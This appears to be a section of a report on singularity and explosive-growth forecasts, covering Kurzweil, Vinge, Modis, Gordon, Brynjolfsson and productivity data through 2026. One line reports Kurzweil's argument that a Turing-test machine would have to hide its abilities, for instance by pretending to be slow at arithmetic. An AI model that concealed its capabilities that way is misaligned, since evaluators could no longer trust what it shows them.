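Vinge's forecast requires an intelligence greater than any human's to exist by the end of 2030, but he gave no test for this. High exam scores would not be enough, because he remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Nor would it be enough for a machine to far surpass people in one field. The route through human-computer interfaces is the easiest to abuse, since an enthusiast could call any scientist with a powerful AI assistant superhuman and declare the forecast fulfilled. A fair test would therefore also require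 the consequences Vinge predicted, with the new intelligence driving progress and people finding that progress harder to understand.

In 1998 Vinge named some symptoms to watch for. One was that engineers would start building their largest systems with unpredictable methods closer to biology, instead of exact instructions. If that happened, he wrote, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. The neural networks behind today's AI, which developers train on examples instead of programming line by line, fit this fairly well, and they began to dominate the field at about the time he suggested. But this change of method can happen without a runaway. His other symptoms bear more directly on whether one is under way. They included lasting unemployment caused by machines, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, and an end to the shortage of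 scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations.

Vinge could still be right about the date and wrong about the runaway. This would happen if a superhuman machine appeared in 2029 but progress then sped up as More and Hanson expected, over several decades and in ways that people could follow.

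## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045

Ray Kurzweil tried to calculate a date from measured trends, whereas Vinge had chosen his window by judgement. Kurzweil argued in a 2001 essay that technical progress speeds up according to a regular law, and he expanded the essay into a 2005 book, The Singularity Is Near. He expects AI to match people by 2029 and the Singularity to follow in 2045.

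### Why he expected progress to speed up

The law begins with a feedback loop in which people use one generation of tools to build the next, as engineers do when they design new chips on existing computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process. The first cells took billions of years to evolve and Homo sapiens only hundreds of thousands, because each stage built on the methods of the last.

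He wrote a small model of this feedback for computers. It assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, the standard growth equation with p = 1, so better tools alone produce ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data on 49 twentieth-century machines curved upward even on a logarithmic axis. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explained this by adding investment to his model, since a technology that works well attracts more of it. If spending grows exponentially at a rate c, the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(ct)W. Its solution is a double exponential, whose percentage growth rate grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds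 any ordinary exponential but doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. The essay gives the wrong solution, in which the exponent rises only with the square of time, but the curve he fitted to the data is a double exponential. The extra acceleration in this model comes from growing spending on computers, which can't outgrow the economy for ever.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but he argues that another then takes over. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. These four transitions are fair evidence that the pattern holds in computing, but weak evidence that it holds for technology in general. Airlines, for example, switched from propellers to jets, but their aircraft have flown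 at about the same speed since the 1960s because nothing affordable has replaced the jet.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. On that basis the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. To get this figure, count the century in ten-year steps and credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240:

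10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

The same method gives 20 years for the whole twentieth century, which is the figure in his essay *Reinventing humanity*. It also explains his claim that the first 25 years of this century would bring a hundred years of progress (20, plus 40, plus half of 80). But a rate that doubles smoothly stays below its closing value for the whole of each decade. Continuous doubling gives a smaller total:

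∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years

The difference hardly matters to Kurzweil's argument. The doubling time matters far more, because a rate that doubled every 20 years would yield only about 900 years of progress. Kurzweil also has no unit for measuring progress.

*Reinventing humanity* also predicts 20 years of progress by 2014 and the same again in the next seven years. The historian Michael Bess objects that such reasoning, taken literally, "quickly veers into the absurd" (Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*). He would be right if each 20 years of progress took half as long as the last, because 14, 7, 3.5 and so on add up to 28, and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, the first four blocks of 20 take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and later blocks keep getting shorter, but progress never becomes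 infinite.

In *The Singularity*, a talk given in March 2001, Kurzweil (2001) said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. That century brought powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear energy and the computer, and world life expectancy roughly doubled, from about 32 years to 66. The 25 years that ended in March 2026 brought smartphones, cheap genome sequencing and AI that can write and program, while life expectancy rose by about seven years. That does not seem like four times the progress of the twentieth century, though nobody can prove it either way without a unit of progress.

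Kurzweil has given more than one date for when the curve of growth became steep. In 2001 he wrote that gains in productivity were "now reaching the steep part of the exponential curve". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that "we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. Neither statement follows from the mathematics, because an exponential has no distinct steep part. In 2001 he also expected the underlying growth rate of the American economy to keep doubling about every decade, which, starting from 3.5% a year, means about 14% by 2021. Growth since 2001 has averaged about 2%.

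### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

His dates rest on the price of computing. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives the brain a capacity of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For machines, he fitted this curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

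Kurzweil's curve reaches the capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race, which he counts as ten billion brains, in about 2049. The curve is so steep that even a large error in the estimate for the brain shifts these dates only a little. He calculates that a brain a thousand times more complex would delay them by nine years, and one a billion times more complex by about 24. An error in the growth rate would shift them more, because it compounds.

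Kurzweil expected the necessary software to come some years after the hardware, from researchers scanning the brain and copying its methods. He predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold text conversations with a computer and with people and try to tell which is which. He first gave this date in 1999 and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He argues that a machine able to pass would already be better than people in most fields and would have to hide it, for instance by pretending to be slow at arithmetic.

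Kurzweil dates the merger of human and machine intelligence to 2045. In his 2005 book, he projected that the computers built each year in the mid-2040s would together perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the 10²⁶ of all human brains. This ratio is the basis for his claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

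Kurzweil chose the multiple of one billion that 2045 marks, and nothing about the curve makes that number special. If computing power doubles every year, it passes a million about ten years earlier and a trillion about ten years later. In 2024, Kurzweil kept the date but lowered the multiple, and he now expects people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

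To show that acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis of this chart, "Countdown to Singularity", shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps between milestones range from hundreds of millions of years at one end to a few decades at the other.

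If the line on such a chart falls tenfold for each tenfold step toward the present, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time left before the chart's end, so the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically. The rate can't have doubled every decade throughout, because it would then have been about a quadrillionth as high in 1500 as in 2000, and no milestones would have occurred before 1500.

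The line stops some 30 years before the present. Kevin Drum, a journalist who then wrote for the Washington Monthly, extended it, and Kelly reproduced the result in The Technium. On the extended line, milestones as important as agriculture should have been arriving months and then days apart by 2006. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil agrees that the line should not be extended, and he bases his date of 2045 on the trend in computing instead.

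Kelly is only partly right about Franklin. If milestones converge on 2029, with each gap about half the time remaining, they would still have been more than a century apart in 1800, so Franklin's line would have levelled off as it neared his own day. To keep it straight, he would have had to add lesser events from recent years. A real end date can therefore be detected in the data and estimated by fitting a curve without setting the date in advance. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* does this for the series Kurzweil used and finds a very close fit with a singularity near 2029. The match with Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is a coincidence. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled independently gives 2027, and both curves closely resemble von Foerster's for population.

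These fits are only as reliable as the lists of events they use. Critics suspect that people divide recent history more finely than the distant past, and Kurzweil's chart has separate points for the computer and the personal computer. He responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a museum, and found the same trend in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked the events himself, but it can't remove a bias shared by the compilers, who were all looking back from modern times. One of the lists was the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, noticed that Sagan seemed to have filled it in month by month and later second by second. Filling in ever smaller units of time produces an acceleration regardless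 of what happened in them.

### Theodore Modis's competing curve

Modis, a physicist, fitted a logistic curve to much the same data and concluded that the acceleration was already over. He collected 302 events from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means a larger jump in complexity. He then fitted two curves to the jumps, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its date.

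Modis calls the first curve exponential because each jump is about 2.1 times the one before. It is hyperbolic in calendar time, since the gaps between milestones shrink by the same factor and add up to only 25 years. The second curve is bell-shaped, the rate of change of a logistic. Starting from the last milestone on his list, in about 1995, the two curves give the following dates for the next ones.

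| Next milestone | Accelerating curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2147 |
| Fourth | 2019 | 2271 |
| Infinitely many | about 2020 | never |

Both curves fit the data acceptably. Modis preferred the logistic because it did better on a standard test of fit (a confidence level of 70%, against 30%). But its peak falls around 1990, at the end of the record, so only the last few points could distinguish the curves. Those points were his weakest data, because only two of the thirteen lists, Sagan's and his own, covered the twentieth century. He also assigned arbitrary margins of error to milestones that rested on a single entry. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* notes that the same series could be half of a logistic or the approach to a singularity.

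Modis also concluded that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, but this follows from the symmetry of the logistic formula he chose. His assumption that one law has governed complexity since the Big Bang is doubtful too, because Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that development slowed during the universe's first few billion years.

According to Modis, Kurzweil accepts that such ceilings exist but places them beyond the Singularity, and expects new S-curves to keep replacing old ones until then. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Neither argument establishes when growth will level off.

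In his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones the accelerating curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 never appeared. He thought the milestone his logistic curve predicted for around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived, as important as the Internet, and expected the next in 2050–2052. If AI's date is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it came about ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted and about fourteen years later than the accelerating curve predicted.

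Modis has also moved his date for the slowdown. In 2002 he dated the fastest change to about 1990, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) he says that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". Logistic forecasts tend to err by setting the ceiling too low. In 2005 Modis thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans are now online.

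### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date on other grounds in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could develop that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

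Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists examine the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Kurzweil's timetable needed neuroscience to accelerate enormously, which better scanners and faster computers don't ensure if each new theory is harder to find than the last. Economists have reported a similar fall in research productivity in other fields.

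Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He repeated an argument from 2001, that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks because the genome that specifies it is small. He put the initial design at about 100 million bytes once the genome's redundancy is removed. Since the brain repeats patterns many times, researchers would have to learn only the patterns. He also argued that software improves as fast as hardware. On one benchmark planning problem, better algorithms had brought a 43,000-fold gain over fifteen years in which processors became about 1,000 times faster.

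The genome argument is weaker than it sounds, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and Kurzweil himself says that experience increases the brain's complexity more than ten-million-fold. The writer Lincoln Cannon gave a simpler answer in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), pointing out that people can copy and simulate systems without understanding them.

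Allen's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Neuroscientists still have no detailed theory of how the brain produces thought, but AI developers went ahead without one by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. They don't fully understand the networks either. This approach is closest to Allen's third route, building something from scratch. Kurzweil was also wrong about the route, since he had called copying the brain the "most compelling scenario" for getting the software.

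### How his predictions have fared

In 2024 Kurzweil said that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and in talks in 2025 he was still predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. His best evidence is how far other forecasters have moved toward him. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level AI around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date of 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026. He deserves credit for this, since many people in 1999 thought no machine would ever pass the Turing test.

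The computing trend behind the date has held up less well. By Kurzweil's own figures, a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005, but his 2001 formula required an increase of about 200,000 times by 2023. He now gives the doubling time as sixteen months. It was about a year in 2001 and, by his formula, should have fallen to eleven months by 2023. The logarithmic chart in his 2024 book shows a roughly straight line, which means the growth is exponential, with no sign of the double exponential.

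*Halfway to the Singularity* finds that $1,000 in 2023 bought a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted. If that power doubled every sixteen months from then on, $1,000 of computing would match all human brains combined in about 2077 instead of 2049. AI still advanced on schedule, partly because companies built data centres costing billions instead of relying on $1,000 machines. The 2029 date could therefore prove right even though computing power per dollar has fallen behind the curve he used to support it.

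Kurzweil rates his wider record of predictions much higher than independent reviewers do. In 2010 he reviewed his 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Sotala, asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated fewer than half as true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half as plainly false. Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording, because a prediction that a device will be common can look correct to its author once a few companies sell it.

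The 2001 essay contains several predictions that are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses write images directly onto the retina, and computers disappear as separate objects | 2010 | People carry smartphones; such displays remain rare |
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | About three years late |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2010s | Language models came close in the early 2020s |
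| Chipmakers can no longer shrink transistors | 2019 at the latest | Shrinking has slowed but continues |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | About 2023 | About a hundred times short |
| Blood-cell-sized robots scan the brain from inside | About 2030 | No such robots exist |

Kurzweil's predictions about computers mostly came true late or in part. His predictions that needed new devices inside the body have been much less accurate. The 2045 date depends on such devices, because he expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to it during the 2030s.

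The 2029 prediction may be hard to score. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, which is still unsettled, calls for much longer interviews. Kurzweil has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could win him the bet without passing that far harder test.

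## The claim that computing reached its turning point around 2006, and the evidence that innovation was slowing

Kurzweil put the decisive date decades ahead. In 2011 the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Andrew McAfee argued that computing had already entered its explosive phase in about 2006. But American productivity growth had just fallen by half, and other scholars thought the fastest change came between the 1870s and the 1960s.

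### The second half of the chessboard

In an old story, the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. All 64 squares would take 18 quintillion grains, a pile bigger than Mount Everest. Kurzweil used the story to show why steady doubling surprises people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of their 2011 book, later applied it to the use of computers in business.

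The blog post *Moore's Law and the second half of the chessboard* (2015) reprints the book's calculation. Brynjolfsson and McAfee started in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis made information technology a category of business investment, and assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months. Thirty-two doublings take 48 years, so computing reached the second half of the chessboard in 2006. From then on, they argued, doublings would bring "jaw-dropping results". Their early examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz Jeopardy! They repeated the date in their 2014 book, *The Second Machine Age*.

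They admitted that nobody could answer the question precisely. The date depends entirely on the choice of starting point, doubling time and number of squares on the board.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Board | Second half begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, IT becomes an investment category | 18 months | Chess, 64 squares | 2006 |
| 1947, first transistor | 18 months | Chess, 64 squares | 1995 |
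| 1971, first commercial microprocessor | 18 months | Chess, 64 squares | 2019 |
| 1958 | 24 months | Chess, 64 squares | 2022 |
| 1958 | 18 months | Shogi (Japanese chess), 81 squares | 2018 |
| 1958 | 18 months | International draughts, 100 squares | 2033 |

The doubling works the same way in both halves of the board. *Checkerboard puzzle, Moore's Law and growth prospects* (2013) quotes The Economist as writing that in the second half, each round of innovation is as powerful as all the previous rounds combined. The same is true of every square after the first. The third square, for example, holds four grains, one more than the first two squares combined.

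Since the curve has no knee, a threshold has to be set by something outside it, which in the story is the size of the harvest. The Economist calculated that the emperor's total debt reaches the world's annual rice crop on the 55th square. Computing would reach that square in 2039 on Brynjolfsson and McAfee's timetable. For computers, the equivalent threshold would be the power needed to do some economically important job, which differs from job to job.

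Brynjolfsson and McAfee had some evidence that computers were crossing such levels. In The New Division of Labor, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not take over, and Google's car was soon doing it. But a working prototype doesn't change an economy, and although Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2012 that engineers had largely met the challenge of driving on populated roads, no company offered driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

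Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, thought the weakest part of the book was the belief that Moore's law could continue indefinitely. The claim in the summary is only that the pace would last at least another decade. The inference from faster chips to a faster economy is a greater weakness, because doubling a chip's power does not double its owner's productivity.

### Robert Gordon's special century

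In *Off Its Pinnacle*, a summary of his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon (2016) argues that the fastest change came between 1870 and 1970, a century unique in human history. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, antibiotics and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life within a few generations, and life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from 45 to 72. Digital inventions since 1960 have been impressive, but they have mostly affected entertainment, communication and information processing, while food, clothing, housing and transport have changed much less.

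His main measure is labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), he calculates that US labour productivity grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the first of these rates and in 72 years at the last.

Workers can produce more per hour because they are better educated, because they have more equipment, or because of something else. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity and use it as a rough measure of innovation. Gordon finds that education and equipment contributed about as much to growth in output per hour before 1920 and after 1970 as they did in between, so innovation accounts for all of the faster growth in the middle period. By his figures, total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year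 from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Its growth rate rose to 1.03% in the following decade, as offices and shops adopted computers and the Internet, and then fell to 0.4%.

One objection is that these statistics miss much of what digital technology provides, since a free map or encyclopaedia adds almost nothing to measured output. Gordon replies that they missed even more before 1970, including most of the value of clean water, indoor bathrooms and the steep fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890. This is a good reply, because missing output can explain a slowdown only if the amount missed has grown.

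Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.20% a year from 2015 to 2040. He averaged the growth rates of 1970–94 and 2004–15, which gave 1.38%, and subtracted 0.18 points because education levels were rising more slowly. He left out the fast decade between those periods because he thought that replacing paper with computers was a one-time gain. Including it would have raised the forecast only to 1.4%. Growth could be much faster if AI brings a larger or longer boom than computers did. Gordon's history can't rule that out, since it covers only existing inventions.

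### Jonathan Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, dated the peak of innovation per person even earlier, to 1873. In 2005 he took about 7,200 events from a reference book, The History of Science and Technology, and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By then the rate had fallen to about seven important developments a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600, and he projected that by 2024 it would be back at the level of the Dark Ages.

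Much of the decline comes from dividing by population. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so Huebner's rate of seven innovations per billion people per year means about four innovations in 1600 and 45 in 2005. By his own data, the world was innovating more than ten times as fast in 2005. The rate per person still matters for Kremer's model of growth, which requires each additional person to keep producing inventions at something like the old rate.

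Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and did not measure innovation. His own chart of milestones has the same weakness, although its critics suspected the compilers of including too many recent events. Huebner's source may include too few recent events, because historians need time to recognise which discoveries mattered. John Smart, a futurist, added that a growing share of innovation takes place inside machines, where people seldom notice it. The forecast for 2024 now looks absurd, though testing it properly would require a new edition of the book Huebner used.

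### Research productivity and Moore's law

A count of researchers gives a better measure than a count of inventions. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?, which starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the percentage growth that each researcher produces, calculated by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers. The growth rate can be that of total factor productivity, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. The number of researchers is estimated by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't look like extra research.

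Computer chips are their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, or roughly 35% growth a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. There were about 21 doublings, so each needed some 14% more research than the one before to keep the two-year pace.

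Output can thus grow exponentially while research productivity falls, as long as companies add researchers fast enough to make up the difference. This also explains Hanson's observation to Vinge that better computers never seemed to speed up Moore's law. Better tools may have helped the engineers, but the problems were getting harder, and companies kept pace with Moore's law by hiring more engineers.

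Since the 1930s, research effort in the American economy has risen about 23-fold, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. Growth in total factor productivity has therefore dropped to a little over half its earlier rate (23/41 is 0.56). At that rate of decline, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort would have to double that often to keep growth constant.

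These results depend on measuring progress in percentages, which is the right measure here because a claim that growth is becoming explosive is a claim about the percentage rate. Productivity rose if measured by the number of transistors each chip researcher added, which was more than 100,000 times higher in 2014 than in the early 1970s. The figure for the whole economy is less certain than the one for chips, because some research improves health or the environment in ways that economic output doesn't capture, and American firms also use ideas from abroad.

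Harder problems make explosive growth less likely, but they don't rule it out. If the supply of researchers grew much faster than the difficulty of their problems, progress would speed up. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, apply this reasoning to AI that does research.

### The slowdown after 2005 and the case for delayed gains

American productivity growth slowed around 2006, when, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's count, computing reached the second half of the chessboard. According to *Understanding and addressing the modern productivity paradox*, growth averaged over 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005 and then fell by half. If the earlier rate had continued, the US economy would have been about $4.2 trillion, or roughly a fifth, larger by the end of 2019.

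Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) list several explanations for the slowdown. One is Gordon's view that computers had brought a one-time gain that was now exhausted. Another is that good ideas still exist but have become harder to develop, as the research on chips suggests. Brynjolfsson favours a third, that a major new technology at first makes productivity look worse and later improves it.

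Economists call a technology such as steam power, electricity or the computer "general-purpose" because almost every industry can use it. To benefit, a company has to retrain its staff, redesign its processes and often reorganise itself. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) explains how this work distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the business around AI. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, because accountants treat the redesign as an expense rather than as output. If all 100 employees can later produce 120 units a day, measured productivity jumps by a third. That overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, so Brynjolfsson, Syverson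 and the economist Daniel Rock named the pattern the productivity J-curve.

Brynjolfsson said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits. He expects AI to be faster because companies can use it without special hardware or skills.

Productivity figures alone can hardly refute this argument, which is a weakness. Syverson writes that the dip can last well over a decade, so even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. Supporters can explain slow growth as the result of investment and fast growth as the return on it. Testing the idea requires separate evidence, such as how much firms spend on reorganising and whether the firms that spend the most go on to gain the most.

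### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet $400 on US productivity growth. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in US private nonfarm businesses grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to the terms McAfee quotes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026).

Gordon argued that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed growth to speed up by more than 60%. Syverson puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, so a rise of only 20% would be enough. Revisions to the data and a different starting quarter can each shift a ten-year average by a few tenths of a point.

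Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, so for Gordon to win, it would have to grow by less than about 1% a year from now until the end of 2029. That is possible, since it grew about that slowly for much of the 2010s. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson's side a 66% chance, which seems low given his lead.

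Unlike the chessboard argument, the bet sets a clear threshold in advance. But it tests only whether productivity grew faster than 1.8% a year, not why. Brynjolfsson could win because working habits changed after the pandemic. Even a win due entirely to AI would be far from showing explosive growth, since productivity growing at 1.8% a year takes 39 years to double.

### Whether AI is visible in the figures to November 2026

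The latest official figures came out on 5 November 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that nonfarm business productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% between July and September. Output rose at a 3.7% rate, while hours worked barely changed. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the full year. It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

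Productivity growth estimates for a single quarter are a poor guide because they can be revised substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, then lowered its estimate to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. BLS also revises longer averages. In March 2026, it raised its estimate of average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because it had lowered its estimate of hours worked.

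Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the years before, but still more slowly than the 2.82% a year Gordon gives for 1920–70. The real gap is probably larger, because Gordon's figure covers the total economy, while the BLS figures exclude government, where measured productivity hardly grows.

Syverson finds that growth picked up in mid-2022, after the large swings of the pandemic, and has since run at about 2.2% a year. He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022 and AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Another possible cause is that more people changed jobs and started businesses during the pandemic, a shift that began at about the right time. AI could be contributing now, since by 2025 spending on it was large enough to stand out in national investment figures.

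That spending could raise output per hour without any faster innovation. RAND points out that a temporary surge in investment can do this by giving workers more equipment. But Syverson reports the same recent pattern in total factor productivity, which accounts for equipment, so investment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Brynjolfsson is more confident. In a Financial Times editorial that McAfee quotes, he wrote that the 2025 data suggest a move from an investment phase "into a harvest phase". Rock told McAfee that the gains probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up in national figures. If Rock is right, the recent figures are little evidence of the effect of current AI systems. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock have an interest in the answer, as they co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

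Studies of individual workplaces have found much larger effects. In Brynjolfsson's research on customer service agents, some workers' productivity rose by as much as 34% after they began using a language model. But customer service is a small part of the economy, and faster work on one task doesn't always mean more finished output. In March 2025 Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Marketplace that the effects across the economy still looked "quite negligible". He expected them to take a couple of years to appear in the federal data.

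Syverson looked for AI's effect by comparing sectors. He used a 2025 Census Bureau survey to measure how widely firms in each sector had adopted AI, and calculated how much the sector's contribution to national productivity growth had changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25. The contribution had risen more in sectors that used more AI, such as information, finance and professional services, than in mining, construction or restaurants. But the relationship was so weak that it could be due to chance. Retail weakened it most, because its productivity accelerated strongly with little use of AI. Without retail the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

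Even a strong correlation would not show that adopting AI raised productivity. The survey measured adoption at the end of the period, so sectors that were already improving may have had more money and skills to adopt AI. Sectors such as finance and information also use more software of every kind and could switch to remote work more easily in 2020, and either difference could have raised their productivity without AI.

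## Extrapolations of world economic output to a date in this century

Gordon's figures cover one country for about 150 years, but the growth of the world economy has sped up greatly over thousands of years. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* estimates that, starting from the year 0, successive doublings of world output took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. Some researchers treat the last fifty years as a pause in the long acceleration and have extended the curve to a date in this century.

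### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration by a special property of ideas. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but everyone can use the idea of a plough. An invention therefore costs no more to make in a large population than in a small one, and it benefits more people. His basic model has four steps:

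1. Output depends on technology (A), population (N) and a fixed amount of land: Y = A × N^a. The exponent a is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.
2. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income has fallen back. Technology therefore sets the number of people the world can feed. If a is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
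3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Since population keeps pace with technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size: (dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − a).

The last line is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the curve that von Foerster fitted to population in 1960. The third step is the easiest to doubt, because it assumes that improving advanced technology by 1% is no harder than improving primitive technology by 1%. Kremer also tried a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. With a at 2/3, p falls to about 1.67, which is still hyperbolic. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if ideas get harder to find, provided that better technology keeps increasing the population. In a fuller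 version of the model, incomes slowly rise and richer parents have fewer children, so the acceleration eventually stops.

Kremer tested the model on the population record. By his figures, world population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from then until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. He found the same link between population size and growth rate in three other sets of world estimates and in separate figures for Europe, China and India.

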